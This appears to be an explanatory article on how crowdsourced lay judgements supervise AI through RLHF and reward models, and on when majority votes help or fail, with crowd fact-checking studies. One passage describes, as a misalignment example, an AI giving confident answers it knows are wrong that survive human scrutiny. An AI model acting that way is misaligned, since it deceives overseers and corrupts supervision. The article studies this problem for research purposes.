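# Crowdsourced human judgements as supervision for AI on claims the annotators cannot check

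## How lay judgements supervise AI, and what annotators cannot check

Crowdsourced human judgement is a way of supervising AI systems in which many people, called *annotators* or raters, label, score or compare what a model produces. Many annotators are lay people who find the work through online platforms. Developers of large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) use annotators' judgements to train and test models. Social networks and researchers also use lay judgements for crowdsourced fact-checking, in which ordinary readers rate news stories or posts.

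A fact-checking crowd usually judges whether a claim is true. An annotator of chatbot answers usually gives a *preference judgement*, a choice of the better of two answers based on truth as well as clarity, tone and whether the answer did what the user asked. Both groups often have no way to tell whether what they read is true.

### From a preference to a trained model

Suppose a user asks a chatbot when the first bridge across the Bosphorus in Istanbul opened, and the developer has the model write two answers. Answer A gives the correct year, 1973, in one short sentence. Answer B gives 1957 and adds a paragraph about the engineers and the opening ceremony. An annotator reads both and clicks on B because it is fuller and nothing in it looks wrong. The claim that the bridge opened in 1957 is a *plausible falsehood*, a false statement that most annotators would accept under the conditions of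 the task.

Developers then use the click to train a model through *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that produced OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors after a screening test. The contractors first wrote good answers, and OpenAI trained GPT-3, its language model at the time, to imitate them. The contractors then compared the model's answers to about 33,000 prompts. To speed this up, each contractor ranked four to nine answers to the same prompt; a ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons.

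These comparisons train a *reward model*, a second model that reads a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number. The link between the number and the click is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. If the two answers have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that an annotator prefers A to B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

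where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores mean a 50% chance for each answer. A lead of 1 means 73%, and a lead of 2 means 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as they can: each comparison adds a penalty of $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$, which grows large when the rejected answer has the higher score. Only differences matter, so adding ten points to every answer changes nothing.

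In the bridge example, if 60 in every 100 annotators would choose the 1957 answer, the best-fitting scores put it about 0.4 above the true one. The formula has no term for truth. A reward model learns to predict which answer similar annotators would pick under the same instructions, so truth affects its predictions only as far as the annotators recognise it and care about it. The model also learns to favour habits that the instructions encourage. InstructGPT hedged on easy questions, replying, for example, that nobody could accurately predict what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this is partly because they told their contractors to reward answers that admit uncertainty.

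In the last stage no person reads the answers. The model responds to another 31,000 or so prompts, the reward model scores each response, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. The algorithm maximises, on average,

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $\pi$ the probability that the model in training gives to that answer, and $\pi_0$ the probability that the model gave to it before this stage began. The second term, weighted by $\beta$, is a penalty for drifting from the starting point. It is included because a reward model only roughly approximates its annotators' judgements, and training too hard for a high score produces answers that the reward model scores too highly. (In their preferred version, Ouyang and colleagues also mixed in some ordinary text prediction to stop the model from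 losing skills it already had.) In the Bosphorus example, the click on answer B therefore slightly raises the score of confident, detailed answers in general, including answers on subjects that no annotator ever saw.

To limit costs, most of the comparisons used to train InstructGPT were each labelled by only one contractor, so mistakes could not be corrected by majority vote. Any averaging out of individual mistakes happens when the reward model is fitted to many thousands of comparisons.

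### Votes as a test

Developers also use the same kind of click to measure models. Annotators compare answers from two systems, and the developer reports a *win rate*, the share of comparisons that one system wins. This was the main measure for InstructGPT. Contractors preferred its largest version to plain GPT-3 85% of the time, and they even preferred a version less than a hundredth the size of GPT-3 to GPT-3 itself. The website LMArena ranks models by votes from visitors, who put a question to two unnamed models and choose the better reply.

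Testing and training are hard to keep apart. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports that NVIDIA trained the reward model for its language model of that name partly on votes from LMArena. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained a model without human labels, using AI graders that apply written criteria, but then used human judges to test it. On creative writing, the judges preferred the trained model to the original 70.5% of the time.

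Readers' preferences come close to measuring what matters in a short story, but not whether the opening date given for a bridge is correct. Ouyang and colleagues measured truthfulness separately. Their contractors flagged invented information in tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only information from the supplied text. The rate fell from 41% for GPT-3 to 21% for InstructGPT, a large improvement, but on claims that contractors could check against that text. The team also found gains on TruthfulQA, a public set of questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions.

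### What an annotator cannot check

An annotator *cannot check* a claim if they cannot establish whether it is true with the time, evidence and knowledge that the task allows. This depends on the task as much as on the claim. A contractor can verify a sentence in a summary while the source text is on the screen, but not without it. Almost anyone can find the year the Bosphorus Bridge opened if they have a browser and two minutes, but few can give it in twenty seconds without a browser.

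Annotators let false claims through for different reasons, and the reason matters. Sometimes they could check a claim but don't. For example, an annotator with a browser open may take an answer on trust because they are paid per item and lose money by looking things up. Better incentives might be enough to fix this, since the annotator was able to check the claim.

At other times annotators are willing and capable but would need more time or better sources. Ouyang and colleagues mention summaries of whole books as a task that people find difficult to evaluate directly. Someone who has read a novel needs no special training to notice that a summary includes a death that never happens in the last chapter, but reading the novel takes ten hours and the annotator has perhaps ten minutes. An annotator who was shown that chapter could check the claim.

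Lay people could not check some claims even with an afternoon and full access to the internet. The best-known measurement of this comes from GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that David Rein and colleagues released in 2023. Specialists wrote the questions so that a web search would not reveal the answers. Skilled people from outside the field then tried them with unrestricted web access, spending more than half an hour on average. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that they got 34% right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four options. People who held or were pursuing doctorates in the relevant field got 65%, or 74% after excluding questions on which the experts later recognised mistakes.

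Motivated, educated people scored about nine percentage points better than guessing after half an hour of searching. Few annotation tasks allow close to that much effort per item. Expertise greatly reduces the problem, but a quarter to a third of the experts' answers still did not match the key.

GPQA also shows how much models have improved relative to the people who judge them. GPT-4 scored 39% when the benchmark came out, a little above the non-experts. Developers now mostly report scores on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that both expert annotators answered correctly and most of the non-experts got wrong. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model's September 2026 launch announcement, lists 96.0% for GPT-6 Astra, 95.3% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and 93.7% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. In the same month Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that compares models, dropped the test from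 its index because models had saturated it. The percentages for people and current models come from different sets of questions, so subtracting them doesn't give a valid measure of the gap, but current models clearly rank above people.

On questions of this kind, when a non-expert and a current model disagree, the non-expert is probably wrong, and has little chance of picking out the few answers the model does get wrong. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, treats this as a general condition of supervision, in which overseeing a system more capable than the overseer is difficult and gets harder as the gap widens. One of its examples of a misaligned system is one that gives confident answers that survive human scrutiny, although the system knows, in a broad sense of the word, that they are incorrect.

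The recorded data show which answer an annotator chose but not why, so laziness, lack of time and lack of knowledge all look alike. Developers can ask annotators to skip items they lack the expertise to judge, as Ouyang and colleagues generally did. This is sensible, but it works best on claims that look difficult, because an annotator who has no idea that the year 1957 is doubtful has no reason to skip the item.

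### Agreement and accuracy

Developers usually cannot tell how often their annotators are right, so they report *agreement*, which is how often annotators give the same answer. *Accuracy* is how often a judgement matches a *reference label*, the answer that the researchers treat as correct, such as a professional fact-checker's verdict or an expert's label.

If five annotators compare the two answers about the bridge and all choose 1957, their agreement is perfect and their accuracy is zero. If three of them choose the true answer to another question and two choose the false one, accuracy rises to 60%, but only four of the ten possible pairs of annotators agree. A developer who kept only the items with high agreement would keep the bridge question, which every annotator got wrong, and discard the one that most got right.

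The contractors for InstructGPT agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Two people choosing at random between two answers would agree about half the time, so the contractors did share a standard. A second group, whom OpenAI hired without the screening test, agreed more often, at 77.3%. They were not necessarily better judges, and may have relied more heavily on whatever is easiest to see in an answer. We can't tell from agreement rates alone, because no reference label exists for "the better answer".

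Descriptions of reward models also use the word "accuracy", which can mislead here. Ouyang and colleagues report that their reward models had an accuracy of 72.4% on the contractors whose choices they were trained on and 69.6% on held-out contractors. In both cases the models were predicting preferences, so these figures measure how often they agreed with the contractors.

### Where lay feedback stands in 2026

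In 2022 human comparisons supplied almost the whole reward signal for InstructGPT, but human feedback is now one of several sources of reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) groups current reinforcement learning for language models by the source of its reward: human feedback, automatic verification, or rubrics. Automatic verification suits mathematics and programming, where a computer can compare the result with a known solution. A rubric lists explicit criteria for a good answer, and an AI grader scores the answer on each one.

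The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), on a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, describes three ways of scoring responses in the general stage of training. Fixed rules score whatever a rule can capture, such as the format of an answer. Where a reference answer exists, an AI grader compares the model's response with it. A reward model trained on human preferences scores responses to queries that have no reference answer, with the aim of making them more helpful and engaging.

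Frontier AI developers still pay lay people to help supervise their models. Anthropic's September 2026 system card (the report that accompanies a release) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes engaging crowd workers through data-work platforms for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing (trying to provoke bad behaviour). The passage gives no numbers, so readers cannot tell from it how much of the training signal comes from these workers. Ordinary users also contribute. Anthropic may train on data from user feedback and bug reports, and OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists interactions with ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex among the sources, subject to users' privacy settings. The same summary mentions examples of real knowledge work created by experienced professionals, and synthetic data generated by other AI models.

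Experts cost far more than crowd workers. In *Metric Match*, Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026) put the price of an oncologist's labelling at up to $500 an hour, which partly explains the appeal of AI graders. But developers decide whether to trust an AI grader by comparing its scores with human ones, and *Metric Match* is a method for choosing which items people should label for that comparison. If the human labellers could not check the claims, a grader can pass by making the same mistakes they did.

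Developers have thus shifted their use of human preferences from questions with a known answer to open-ended requests, but the answers to these requests still contain factual claims. A plan for a week in Istanbul has no single correct form, so no rule can mark it right or wrong, yet it may state when a museum closes, whether a visitor needs a visa and when the first bridge opened. Unless a rubric covers those details, they are scored only by a prediction of what annotators would have liked.

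## When more annotators help and when they make things worse

When a label depends on one person's judgement, as most of the labels used to train InstructGPT did, the obvious safeguard is to ask more people and take the majority answer. This is the simplest form of *aggregation*, which is any rule for combining several judgements of one item into one. Majority voting often works very well, but on some items extra annotators make the result worse, and the developer can't easily tell which items those are.

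### Condorcet's jury theorem

The case for majority voting goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher who published his jury theorem in 1785. It concerns a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Suppose that every voter has the same probability $p$ of being right and that $p$ is above one half. Suppose also that the votes are independent, so that one voter's mistake makes a mistake by another no more likely. Then, as *Bridging Dependence* (2026) restates the theorem for groups with an odd number of members, a correct majority becomes more likely as the group grows, and its probability approaches 1. For $n$ voters it is

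$$P_n(p) = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

Each term is the probability that exactly $k$ voters are right, and the sum runs over every $k$ that makes a majority. If three annotators are each right 60% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.216 and exactly two with probability 0.432, so the majority is right about 65% of the time. With 25 such annotators, the majority is right about 85% of the time.

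If each annotator is right only 40% of the time, the same calculation shows that a majority vote is right 35% of the time with three annotators and about 15% with 25. Voting amplifies the individuals' tendency to be right or wrong, so a developer would do better to ask one of these annotators than all 25.

### A set with some misleading items

Real annotators do well on some items and badly on others. A *misleading item* is one on which the typical annotator is more likely to be wrong than right, like the Bosphorus question if 60 in every 100 annotators choose 1957. Imagine a set in which 80% of the items are ordinary and annotators get them right 70% of the time. The other 20% are misleading, and annotators get those right 35% of the time. Applying the formula to each kind of item separately gives these accuracies for a majority vote:

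| Annotators per item | Ordinary items | Misleading items | Whole set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 35% | 63% |
| 5 | 84% | 24% | 72% |
| 25 | 98% | 6% | 80% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 0% | 80% |

The extra votes were worth buying on balance, since they raised overall accuracy from 63% to 80%, as the last column shows. Accuracy on ordinary items rose by 28 percentage points, which added about 23 points to the total because those items make up four-fifths of the set. Accuracy on the misleading items fell from 35% to 6%, but this took only about 6 points off the total, so a developer who looks only at the last column would miss it.

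But the remaining mistakes are concentrated on misleading items, which account for about a third of a single annotator's mistakes and more than nine in ten of those left after a vote of 25. If the misleading items cluster in one topic, the vote could mislabel nearly everything on that topic while the dataset still passes an overall check.

The votes themselves give little warning. On a typical ordinary item 17 or 18 of the 25 annotators choose the correct answer, and on a typical misleading item about 16 choose the wrong one. Without a reference label, both look like the same mildly divided vote. Unanimity has the same problem. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, point out that a unanimous panel looks the same to its user whether everyone is right or everyone is wrong. If $K$ independent voters all agree, the probability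 that they are right is

$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^K}$$

For five annotators this comes to 99% on an ordinary item in the example and 4% on a misleading one.

Beyond 25 annotators there is almost nothing left to gain. An unlimited crowd gets every ordinary item right and every misleading one wrong, so its accuracy equals the share of ordinary items. Whether that beats a single annotator depends on the mix. Write $g$ for the share of ordinary items, $a$ for an individual's accuracy on them and $b$ for an individual's accuracy on the misleading ones. The large crowd does better when

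$$g(1-a) > (1-g)\,b$$

The left side counts the individual mistakes that the crowd corrects, and the right side counts the correct individual answers that it overrules. In the example, the crowd is more accurate than a single annotator as long as misleading items make up less than about 46% of the set.

The condition is harder to meet when individuals are already good at the ordinary items, because a crowd then has few errors to correct. If annotators are right 90% of the time on 60% of the items and 40% of the time on the rest, one annotator scores 70%, five score 72%, 25 score 66% and an unlimited crowd scores 60%. Research by Mirta Galesic and colleagues suggests that small groups often do best in practice too. The Santa Fe Institute, where Galesic works, says groups of five to seven are likely to beat larger ones on questions such as who will win an election or which diagnosis fits a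 patient.

### Correlated votes

In the mixed set the annotators vote independently on each item, yet across the whole set their mistakes go together. If one annotator gets an item wrong, the item is more likely to be a misleading one, so the next annotator is more likely to get it wrong as well. The correlation $r$ between two annotators' mistakes measures this. It is 0 when the mistakes are unrelated and 1 when they always coincide. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, uses a formula from survey statistics to convert $n$ correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones:

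$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\,r}$$

With $r = 0.2$, 25 annotators count as about 4.3. A thousand annotators count as just under 5, because the effective number can never exceed $1/r$. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) gives an approximation for what this does to a majority vote:

$$P \approx \Phi\left(\frac{p - 1/2}{\sqrt{p(1-p)/n_{\text{eff}}}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal curve. Independent annotators with 60% accuracy reach 85% in a group of 25. With a correlation of 0.2, the same group reaches about 66%, and a thousand people reach only about 68%.

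In the mixed set the correlation is 0.08, so 25 annotators count as about eight independent ones. The approximation then gives 78%, close to the exact 80%. A developer who knew only that individuals average 63% and assumed independent votes would have expected about 91%. The difference comes from *shared error*, a mistake that many annotators make on the same item for the same reason, so voting does not cancel it.

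Correlation between annotators' errors doesn't always limit the accuracy of a majority vote. Suppose annotators are right 80% of the time on easy items and 60% of the time on hard ones. Their errors are correlated because everyone does worse on the hard items, but the majority vote of a large enough crowd is still almost always right on both. Ladha (1992), in *The Condorcet Jury Theorem, Free Speech, and Correlated Votes*, showed that Condorcet's conclusion still holds if the average correlation between votes is small enough. The effective number of annotators is therefore a useful warning about correlated errors, but not a complete measure of the harm they do. Adding annotators can't fix the items on which a shared influence makes the typical annotator right less than half the time.

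The philosopher Dietrich (2008) goes further and argues that no single way of understanding the probabilities justifies both of Condorcet's premises. In the mixed set, for example, annotators are right more often than wrong when we average over all the items, but their votes are then not independent. The votes are independent if we consider each item separately, but annotators are wrong more often than right on a fifth of the items.

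A minority with a shared habit can be enough to cause this. *Decision accuracy in complex environments is often maximized by small group sizes* (Kao and Couzin, 2014) models animal groups in which some members act on their own information and others follow a cue that the whole group can see. The same arithmetic applies to annotators. Suppose three-quarters of a large crowd judge from what they happen to know and are right 60% of the time, while the other quarter always choose the longer answer. The first group gives the true answer 45% of all votes, so it loses unless it is also the longer answer, in which case the other quarter raise its share to 70%. The quarter who choose by length therefore decide every item, and the crowd is right exactly as often as the longer answer is.

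Kohli compared human annotators with AI judges on datasets in which 100 people had labelled each item, for example by judging whether one sentence follows from another. Nine AI judges from seven model families counted as only about two independent votes, and giving some judges more weight than others recovered little of the loss. Ten human labels counted as 4.0 to 5.8 votes, depending on the dataset, which implies a correlation between annotators of about 0.08 to 0.16. The human figures are probably too favourable, because Kohli counted a label as a mistake when it differed from the majority of the same 100 annotators, so any item that most of them got wrong was recorded as one they got right.

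### Confidence follows the common answer

A developer could ask annotators how confident they are and give the confident ones more weight, but this would help only if people felt less sure when they were wrong. Koriat (2012), in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, examined when this works. In one study, 41 psychology students answered 105 two-choice general-knowledge questions and rated their confidence from 50% to 100%. The set deliberately included many deceptive questions. The students clearly favoured one answer on 48 of the 105 questions, and that answer was correct for 35 and wrong for 13.

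On the 35 questions that most students got right, students who answered correctly averaged 81% confidence and those who answered incorrectly averaged 67%. On the 13 misleading questions, which most students got wrong, the averages were 66% for correct answers and 71% for incorrect ones. In both cases, students who chose the more popular answer were more confident. Koriat suggests that people draw on largely shared associations and feel sure when most of those that come to mind support the same answer. For example, when two people are asked whether the capital of Australia is Canberra or Sydney, the more confident one is more likely to be wrong.

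Koriat then paired participants on paper, without their conferring, and took the more confident member's answer to each item. The participants judged which of two lines was longer or which of two shapes was larger, and the materials again included many items likely to fool most people. On items that the majority got right, the more confident answer was correct 86% of the time, compared with 82% for the better member of the pair. On items that the majority got wrong, it was correct 20% of the time, compared with 27% for the better member. The less confident answer did best on those items, at 32%, but using this result requires already knowing which items are misleading. The general-knowledge questions showed a smaller drop on misleading items, from 23% to 19%, which Koriat reports was not statistically significant.

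### A crowd with money at stake

Some annotators are wrong because they don't try, so a crowd with a reason to care might do better. Simmons, Nelson and colleagues (2011), in *Intuitive Biases in Choice Versus Estimation*, had American football fans wager more than $20,000 on games over a whole season. The fans bet against a point spread, the number of points by which the favourite must win for a bet on it to pay off. The researchers set the spreads too high, which made the weaker team the better bet.

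The crowd predicted the favourite 89% of the time. When Simmons and colleagues told bettors that the spreads had been increased, the figure fell only to 83%. The bias grew over the season, even as the fans saw their predictions win and lose. The results fit the idea that people explain their successes and failures in ways that reinforce their first intuition.

Simmons describes that intuition in Data Colada's *How To Win A Football Prediction Contest*. Bettors first think about which team will win, usually the favourite, and few change their minds when they consider the harder question of whether that team will win by enough to beat the spread. Expertise in business or statistics may not help much, since all of Simmons's rivals in a prediction contest at the Wharton business school also leaned towards favourites. The pattern also appears when spreads aren't rigged. Columbia Economics Review's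 *Behavioral Economics in the Age of Sportsbooks* describes Steven Levitt's analysis of about 20,000 bets on National Football League games. In nearly half the games, two-thirds of the bets were on one side, most often the favourite or the home team, and those bets lost more often than they won.

Changing the question did work. When Simmons and colleagues asked fans to estimate the point difference between the two teams, the crowd's predictions were unbiased and more accurate. The fans evidently knew enough to bet well, but the original question let them answer an easier one. So an item can be misleading because of what the task asks as well as what the annotators know. Someone who is asked which of two chatbot answers is better might similarly judge which one reads better instead.

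### How common misleading items are

Koriat sought out deceptive questions, and Simmons and colleagues built theirs, so neither experiment measures how often a crowd meets a misleading item in ordinary use. Most questions are arguably not misleading, and Koriat's own work supports this view. When 60 students judged which of two randomly paired European countries was larger, individuals were right about 78% of the time, and taking the more confident answer from each pair of students raised this to 81%. Students who answered correctly were more confident than those who answered incorrectly on 78 country pairs, and less confident on only nine.

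*Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale* (Simoiu, Sumanth and colleagues, 2019) is the broadest test. The researchers put 1,000 questions on 50 subjects to about 1,700 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Student volunteers sampled the questions at random from collections they found online, though the researchers tried to avoid trivially easy or hopelessly hard ones. On the multiple-choice questions, where guessing would score 25%, the most popular answer was right 72% of the time. Over a whole subject, the crowd ranked at about the 87th percentile of individual participants. On single questions it ranked at about the 60th, because many individuals get any one question right but few are as consistent as the crowd.

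The 72% figure came from people who answered without seeing anyone else's choice. When Simoiu and colleagues showed respondents the most popular answers so far, the figure fell to 67%. When the first few people happened to answer badly, later ones followed them, and the crowd didn't recover. A developer who wants to benefit from many votes should therefore keep annotators from seeing the running total.

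This is good evidence for crowds in general, and a developer choosing between 25 random annotators and one should usually choose the 25. But the most popular answer was wrong on 28% of the multiple-choice questions, even though nobody had picked the questions to deceive. That share depends heavily on how the questions were selected, as the contrast between Koriat's country pairs and deceptive trivia shows. Crowds may do particularly badly on false claims that annotators cannot check, since the ones most likely to be believed on a first reading are the ones that sound right.

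A developer can estimate the share of claims that most annotators get wrong by testing a random sample of the claims they will actually judge. Each sampled claim needs a reference label from experts or reliable documents, and perhaps 25 independent votes cast with the same time and evidence that annotators will have in the real task. The developer then calculates the share of claims on which fewer than half the votes are correct. Average accuracy is not a substitute, because it can look respectable whatever that share is. With 200 claims and a true share of 20%, the estimate would usually fall between 14% and 26%. Claims that split the votes almost evenly will stay uncertain. In Koriat's quiz, 41 students were too few to establish which way people leaned on 57 of the 105 questions.

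To find out whether more votes are worth buying, the developer can draw random groups of one, five and 15 from the 25 votes already collected on each claim and compare how accurate their majorities are, separately for each topic. More annotators help on topics where accuracy rises with group size, but where it falls, the money is better spent on experts or on evidence that the annotators can check. Researchers have done much of this for news stories by comparing panels of lay readers with professional fact-checkers.

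## Choosing raters, items and evidence in experiments with news stories

News stories suit this kind of test because professional fact-checkers can supply the reference labels. In September and October 2021, two research teams published comparisons of lay crowds with professionals, and their conclusions seem to conflict. One team reported that a small crowd could match fact-checkers, while the other reported that none of its crowds performed as well as a single fact-checker.

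### Two results that seem to conflict

The optimistic result comes from Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*. Facebook gave the team 796 links from a sample weighted towards articles that covered civic or health topics, looked likely to be false, or were spreading widely. The team dropped 299 articles that made no factual claim in the headline or opening sentence, and drew 207 at random from those still online. On Mechanical Turk, 1,128 Americans each judged 20 of them from the headline and opening sentence alone, taking about 36 seconds per article. Three professional fact-checkers read all 207 in full and researched the main claim online. Both groups scored each article on seven scales, including accuracy, reliability and lack of bias, and the researchers averaged the seven scores.

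Allen and colleagues compared the groups by how closely their ratings correlated. The average correlation between two fact-checkers' ratings was 0.62. The researchers drew random crowds, half Democrats and half Republicans, and correlated each crowd's average rating with the average of the three fact-checkers. Among readers who also saw which website had published the article, crowds of eight reached 0.58, which is statistically indistinguishable from the correlation between fact-checkers. Crowds of 22 reached 0.66, which is significantly higher than that correlation. Readers who did not see the website needed a crowd of 12 to reach 0.57.

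The team also tested whether the crowd's average could separate the articles that fact-checkers called true from the rest. They measured this with the *AUC* (area under the curve), the probability that the crowd rates a randomly chosen true article above a randomly chosen article that isn't true. Guessing gives 0.5. A crowd of 26 who saw the source reached 0.86, and adding more raters barely raised it. The crowd did much better on the 102 of 207 articles that all three fact-checkers labelled the same way. The AUC levelled off at 0.90 to 0.92 on those and at 0.74 to 0.78 on the other 105. Some of that gap is expected, since a crowd can't reliably match a label that professionals dispute.

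A high AUC does not determine where to draw the line between true and not true. Allen and colleagues chose a cutoff on some articles and applied it to others. Crowds of 26 classified 82.6% of articles correctly in a set where the fact-checkers were unanimous, and 74.2% in a set where they were not. Even in the unanimous set, the crowd was wrong about one time in six, presumably because some articles fell close to the cutoff and others were misleading.

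Godel, Sanderson and colleagues (2021) reached the more pessimistic conclusion in *Moderating with the Mob*. They collected 135 popular articles from low-quality news sites, some left-leaning, some right-leaning and some with no clear slant. Roughly 90 American adults and a panel of professional fact-checkers judged each article within 72 hours of publication, and the panel's most common verdict served as the reference label. Sanderson and Tucker (2021), two members of the team, report the scores in *A Modest Ox*. Under simple rules such as taking the most common answer, random crowds and politically balanced crowds scored below 63% accuracy. Crowds of people with high political knowledge reached 64%. A single fact-checker matched the most common verdict of the other fact-checkers 72.8% of the time.

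Two of the machine learning methods that the team trained on the crowd's answers narrowed the gap, reaching 68% against a professional benchmark of 69.4% for the articles used in that test. Most of the other methods did no better than the simple rules.

### Did the crowd match a fact-checker?

In Allen and colleagues' most quoted finding, the crowd's ratings had a correlation of 0.66 with the average of three fact-checkers' ratings, while individual fact-checkers' ratings had a correlation of 0.62 with each other. The crowd had the easier target, because three people's quirks partly cancel out in an average. A fair test would measure how well a fourth fact-checker's ratings correlate with the same average.

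We can estimate this from the figures in the paper. Put every fact-checker's ratings on a scale with variance 1, and suppose that any two of them correlate at $\rho = 0.62$. The average of three then has variance

$$\frac{3 + 6\rho}{9} = \frac{1 + 2\rho}{3} = 0.747$$

and a standard deviation of 0.864. A fourth fact-checker who correlates at 0.62 with each of the three also has a covariance of 0.62 with their average. Dividing by the standard deviation gives the correlation:

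$$r = \frac{\rho}{\sqrt{(1 + 2\rho)/3}} = \frac{0.62}{0.864} \approx 0.72$$

The right benchmark for the crowd of 22 is therefore about 0.72. The crowd's figure is 0.66, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.61 to 0.71, so the estimated benchmark lies just above the interval.

By the same arithmetic, a crowd that correlates at 0.66 with the fact-checkers' average should correlate at about 0.57 (0.66 × 0.864) with a single fact-checker, which is lower than the 0.62 correlation between fact-checkers. Allen and colleagues made this comparison in their supplementary material and found a difference in the same direction. *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments* (Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues, 2021) draws attention to the comparison and reports that even fifty lay raters were slightly worse than one fact-checker at predicting a single fact-checker's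 judgement.

The formula assumes that a fourth fact-checker would resemble the first three, which is a strong assumption for so small a panel. Resnick and colleagues' data can be used to check it, because they had four journalists rate the same articles. The ratings of two journalists correlated at 0.65 on average. From this, the formula predicts a correlation of 0.74 between one journalist's ratings and the average of the other three, close to the observed 0.73.

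Even so, twenty-two people who each glanced at a headline for half a minute, at a total cost of about $2, came close to matching a professional who had researched the article. Coming close to one fact-checker is a weaker result than being as good as fact-checkers, but people often repeat the stronger claim. For example, *Two Fault Lines* (2026), a paper on the social network X's Community Notes, cites Allen and colleagues for the finding that a small, balanced crowd can match professionals on contested political news.

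Later work supports the weaker version. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) compared crowd ratings with verdicts from two fact-checking organisations, PolitiFact in the United States and RMIT ABC Fact Check in Australia. The crowd's typical rating rose as the expert verdict moved towards true, and the pattern reappeared in a second task with different workers. This is good evidence that crowd ratings carry information about truth, but the typical rating could rise in this way even if the crowd was badly wrong about many individual statements.

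### Items, timing and text

Correcting the benchmark brings the two 2021 studies closer together, since the crowd now does worse than one professional in both. The gap is still wider in Godel and colleagues' experiment, and Sanderson and Tucker suggest three differences that might explain this. Godel and colleagues used only articles from low-quality sites, while Facebook's set also included mainstream ones. They had raters judge new stories, often before any fact-checker or news outlet had looked into them, while many of Facebook's articles were months or years old. They also gave raters the whole article instead of just the headline and opening sentence.

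Resnick and colleagues' experiment helps separate these explanations, because it used 368 articles from both projects. Lay raters from Mechanical Turk scored each article on a seven-point scale for how misleading it was. The researchers then tested how well each panel, lay or professional, predicted the rating of one journalist outside the panel. In the simplest version, raters opened the article and skimmed it for about a minute.

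| | Allen and colleagues | Godel and colleagues | Resnick and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles | 207 from Facebook's sample | 135 popular ones from low-quality sites | 368 from both projects |
| Age when judged | Often months or years | Under 72 hours | Weeks to months, or more |
| What raters read | Headline and opening sentence | Whole article | Whole article, in some groups with outside evidence |
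| Lay panel against one professional | Slightly worse, even with fifty raters | Worse | About equal with eight raters |

Reading the whole article probably helps. When Resnick and colleagues scored their lay raters against Allen and colleagues' fact-checkers on the Facebook articles alone, five or six people who had opened the article predicted a fact-checker's rating as well as another fact-checker did. Even fifty headline readers had not done this. Resnick and colleagues also screened their raters with two short quizzes, which may explain some of the improvement. Access to the full text is therefore unlikely to explain the poor results in Godel and colleagues' study, where raters also had the whole article.

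The choice of items matters more. On 98 articles from low-quality sites, Resnick and colleagues needed about 16 raters to match one journalist, twice as many as for the full set. Journalists also agreed less about these articles, with a correlation of 0.47 between them, compared with 0.65 overall. Still, the crowd did match a single journalist here. In the other study it failed to do so on the same kind of material, so low-quality sources can't fully explain that failure.

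The remaining explanations are timing and luck. Timing is plausible, but nobody has isolated its effect in these comparisons. As for luck, an accuracy score based on 135 articles has a margin of error of about eight percentage points, and Resnick and colleagues point out that a crowd scoring 62% and a journalist scoring 69% could easily be equally good. If the right benchmark is the 72.8% that Sanderson and Tucker report for the simple rules, the gap is about ten points, and chance is a less likely explanation, though still a possible one. The professional benchmark in that study is also flawed, because the researchers had to leave each fact-checker out of the panel that judged their answers. Professionals and crowds were therefore scored against slightly different reference labels, which could have helped or hurt the professionals, depending on how ties were resolved.

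As with Koriat's quizzes, a crowd's score depends heavily on how the researchers chose the items. Allen and colleagues point out that almost everyone can tell that "the earth is a cube" is false, but few people know whether the Pacific is 34,000 or 36,000 feet deep at its deepest. When they ran the same analysis on headlines that researchers had picked by hand for an earlier study, the crowd did substantially better than on Facebook's articles. Even Facebook's set may not represent what circulates on the platform. Allen and colleagues could not audit how the company had selected it, and they acknowledge that Facebook might have supplied easy articles to make its crowdsourcing plans look good.

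How well a crowd scores also depends on which experts provide the reference labels. *Two Fault Lines* cites research by Bhuiyan and colleagues in which crowd ratings of credibility were closer to the views of journalists than to those of scientists. A crowd that usually agrees with fact-checkers may agree less with an immunologist on a claim about vaccines.

### Which raters to choose

Selecting knowledgeable raters seems likely to improve judgements, and the evidence on individual raters supports it. In Allen and colleagues' data, people who scored above the median on a political knowledge test agreed with fact-checkers more than those who scored below it. The same was true of people who did well on a test of cognitive reflection, the habit of thinking an answer through before accepting it.

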